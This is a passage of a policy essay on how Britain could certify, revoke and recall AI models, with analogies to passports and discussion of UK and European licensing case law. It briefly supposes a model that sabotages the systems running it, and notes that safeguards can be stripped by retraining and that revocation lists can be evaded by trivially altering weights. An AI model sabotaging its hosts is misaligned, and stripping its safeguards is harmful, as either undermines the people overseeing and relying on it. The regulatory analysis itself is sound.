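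The United States is the most obvious issuer, because it can give orders to most of the leading developers. But a state that issues passports vouches for its citizens to other states, and the American government was not vouching for Fable 5 to anyone when it restored access. Lutnick based his decision on American national security. Britain had no way to ask for the evidence or to insist that he consider the effect on British hospitals and banks. American permission would also not cover Chinese models.

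Britain could certify models using AISI's tests. Other governments might come to trust the certificates because AISI is good at its job, which is how respected product-testing laboratories gain influence. But the committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Withdrawing a British certificate would warn other countries about a model, but they could ignore the warning.

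An international body could set standards for deployment permits without issuing them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for passports. An AI convention could agree on tests and leave each state to certify the developers based there. The Commons committee is asking for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

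Such a system would be hard to trust, because the American and Chinese governments each want their own companies to succeed and might certify their models too easily. Passports have the same weakness, but when a state issues them carelessly, other countries can demand visas from its citizens. Countries would likewise need to be able to refuse an AI model that its home government had approved, so even a good convention would not remove the need for national powers.

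Identifying a revoked model is the harder technical problem. A passport photograph can identify its holder for years. A regulator could list a revoked model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its file of weights, but changing a single number in the file produces a different fingerprint. Anyone who wanted to keep using the model could make a trivial change that left its behaviour identical, and the copy would no longer match the list. Officials would have to compare models' behaviour or weights, and then argue about how much alteration makes a new model.

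Cloud companies, app stores and large customers could check that a model has a valid certificate, much as airlines check passengers' passports. A cloud company could refuse to host a model without one. But it could only check models it knew about, and a customer who rents computers to run private software does not normally tell the cloud company what the software is.

### Cutting off a hosted model and recalling a published one

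If Parliament gave a minister the power to stop a hosted model, the minister would first order the developer to withdraw it from Britain. Most large companies would probably obey, since blocking British accounts is easy and they have British revenue, staff and customers to protect.

If the developer refused to comply, Britain could work through other companies. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers stop dealing with a website, and to make internet providers or app stores block it. A similar power for AI would stop most ordinary users, but determined users could get round it with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

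Fines are less dependable, because a company with no British staff or assets can ignore them. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan had already said that it would not pay, and had sued Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI and Google have staff and assets in Britain, so they could not ignore a fine so easily.

Open-weight models are harder to recall because a copy keeps working without its developer. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but someone posted them on 4chan within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove copies. Even with copyright law on its side, it could not recall the weights, because people were already running the model on their own machines and publishing modified versions.

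An order to recall a model would be harder to enforce if its developer had published it deliberately, because many more copies would already be in circulation. How much Britain could achieve would depend on who was running them.

| Where the model runs | Whom Britain could order to stop | Who could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| On a developer's servers in Britain | The data centre or the developer | Users served from abroad, unless the order covers that too |
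| On a developer's servers abroad | The developer, then app stores and internet providers | People who disguise their location |
| On a British hospital's own computers, from published weights | The hospital | Nobody at that hospital, if it complies |
| On a private computer, from published weights | The user, once police have found them | Nearly everyone else with a copy |

The third and fourth rows show why a recall works badly. Hospitals, banks and universities would delete the model because they obey the law, but they are the users least likely to misuse it. Criminals and users abroad would keep their copies. A recall might still be worth ordering if the model itself was dangerous, for example if it tended to sabotage the systems that ran it, because law-abiding users would then be at risk.

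An open-weight model is no easier to repair than to recall. Its developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, whereas when Anthropic built a new filter for Fable 5, every user got it at once. People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by retraining it to answer requests it was built to refuse.

Any effective check therefore has to come before a developer publishes the weights. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers for some months and publish the weights only if no serious problems emerged. It could also have testers try to strip out the safeguards, because some users will do so. A licence for publishing weights could require both steps, which would be the natural way to fill the committee's gap on irreversible release.

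But a British licence would bind only developers within Britain's reach. The committee observes that Chinese companies are producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. Britain cannot make a company in Hangzhou delay releasing a model. China's filing system would not impose that delay either, since it mostly covers what chatbots tell the Chinese public. For these models, Britain is left with defences such as fixing software flaws faster than attackers can find them. Narayan reported that two government pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.

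### What a British licence would owe its holder

A licence to deploy hosted models in Britain would need an Act of Parliament, because ministers cannot create a new prerogative. The Act would set out a procedure, and the courts would fill any gaps using older cases about licences.

The most useful of these is *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), a case about boxing. A man who had held and lost other boxing licences applied to the British Boxing Board of Control for a licence to manage boxers, which it had already refused him several times. He asked for a hearing and to be told of anything that counted against him. The Board refused him again without granting either request. In ruling for the Board, the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, distinguished three situations that people tend to confuse.

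| Situation | What fairness required | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture: the authority takes away a licence during its term | An unbiased decision, notice of the charges and a chance to answer them | A regulator revokes permission for a model already in use |
| Expectation: the holder seeks renewal, and has reason to expect it | Treatment closer to forfeiture, since the holder may ask what has changed | A one-year permission for the same model runs out |
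| Application: someone seeks a licence for the first time | An honest decision, free from bias and caprice, but normally no reasons or hearing | A developer asks to release its first model |

Megarry reasoned that when an authority refuses a first application, "nothing is being taken away", and there are usually no charges to answer. A refusal may mean only that the authority was not persuaded. When an authority revokes a licence, it normally does so for a reason that concerns the holder, who may be able to show that the reason is wrong.

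Under the rule for renewals, a regulator could not avoid the duties that come with revocation by issuing very short licences and letting them lapse. If a model had run safely for a year and the regulator declined to renew its permission, the developer could demand to know what had changed.

New versions of a model would cause more trouble, because a developer may replace a model every few months with a more capable one, whereas a boxing manager who renews a licence is the same person as last year. The developer would say it was renewing permission for an established product, while the regulator would call it a first application. The regulator's argument would be better if the new version could do dangerous things the old one could not, and the developer's would be better if it had only fixed errors. An Act should draw this line so that judges do not have to derive it from a case about boxing.

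Courts have since given some first-time applicants more protection than Megarry did. In 1996 the Court of Appeal considered the Home Secretary's refusal to grant British citizenship to Mohamed Al Fayed, the owner of Harrods, and his brother. Although the statute did not require the minister to give reasons, the court held that he should have told the brothers his concerns before refusing, so that they could respond. An AI developer whose first application raised a specific concern, such as a failed security test, would have a good claim to the same treatment.

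The European Convention on Human Rights would add protection for property, but *Tre Traktörer*, the Swedish case about a restaurant's alcohol licence, shows the limits of that protection. Officials revoked the licence with immediate effect in 1983 because of discrepancies in the company's accounts for alcohol sales, and the restaurant closed. The European Court of Human Rights held that the economic interests in running the restaurant were "possessions", and that losing the licence had damaged them. But it treated the revocation as a control on how the company used its property, not as a confiscation, and found that Sweden had struck a fair balance. The company did win its claim that Swedish law had given it no way to challenge the revocation in a court.

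Even an American developer could use the same argument in Britain, because the Convention protects companies' property whatever their nationality. The developer's existing customers and goodwill would probably count as possessions. Profits it hoped to earn would not, so a company refused permission for its first model would have little to protect. *Tre Traktörer* would make it very difficult for Parliament to copy section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, under which a model can be offline for 45 days before any judge may review the order. It would not stop a minister acting against a dangerous model, or normally entitle the developer to compensation.

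National security would not remove these protections, as the UK Supreme Court showed in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury used an anti-terrorism Act to shut a large Iranian bank out of the British financial system without warning, on the ground that the bank's services might help Iran's nuclear programme. A majority of the judges held that the Treasury should have let the bank make its case first, because the Act did not rule this out and a warning would have been practical. A narrower majority also struck the order down because the Treasury had singled out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks posed too.

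Both rulings would help a foreign AI developer. A minister would have to point to a real emergency, such as attackers already using a hosted model, to suspend it without notice. A minister who stopped one company's model but left an equally capable competitor online would also have to explain the difference in treatment to a judge, an explanation critics of the June order never got from Lutnick.
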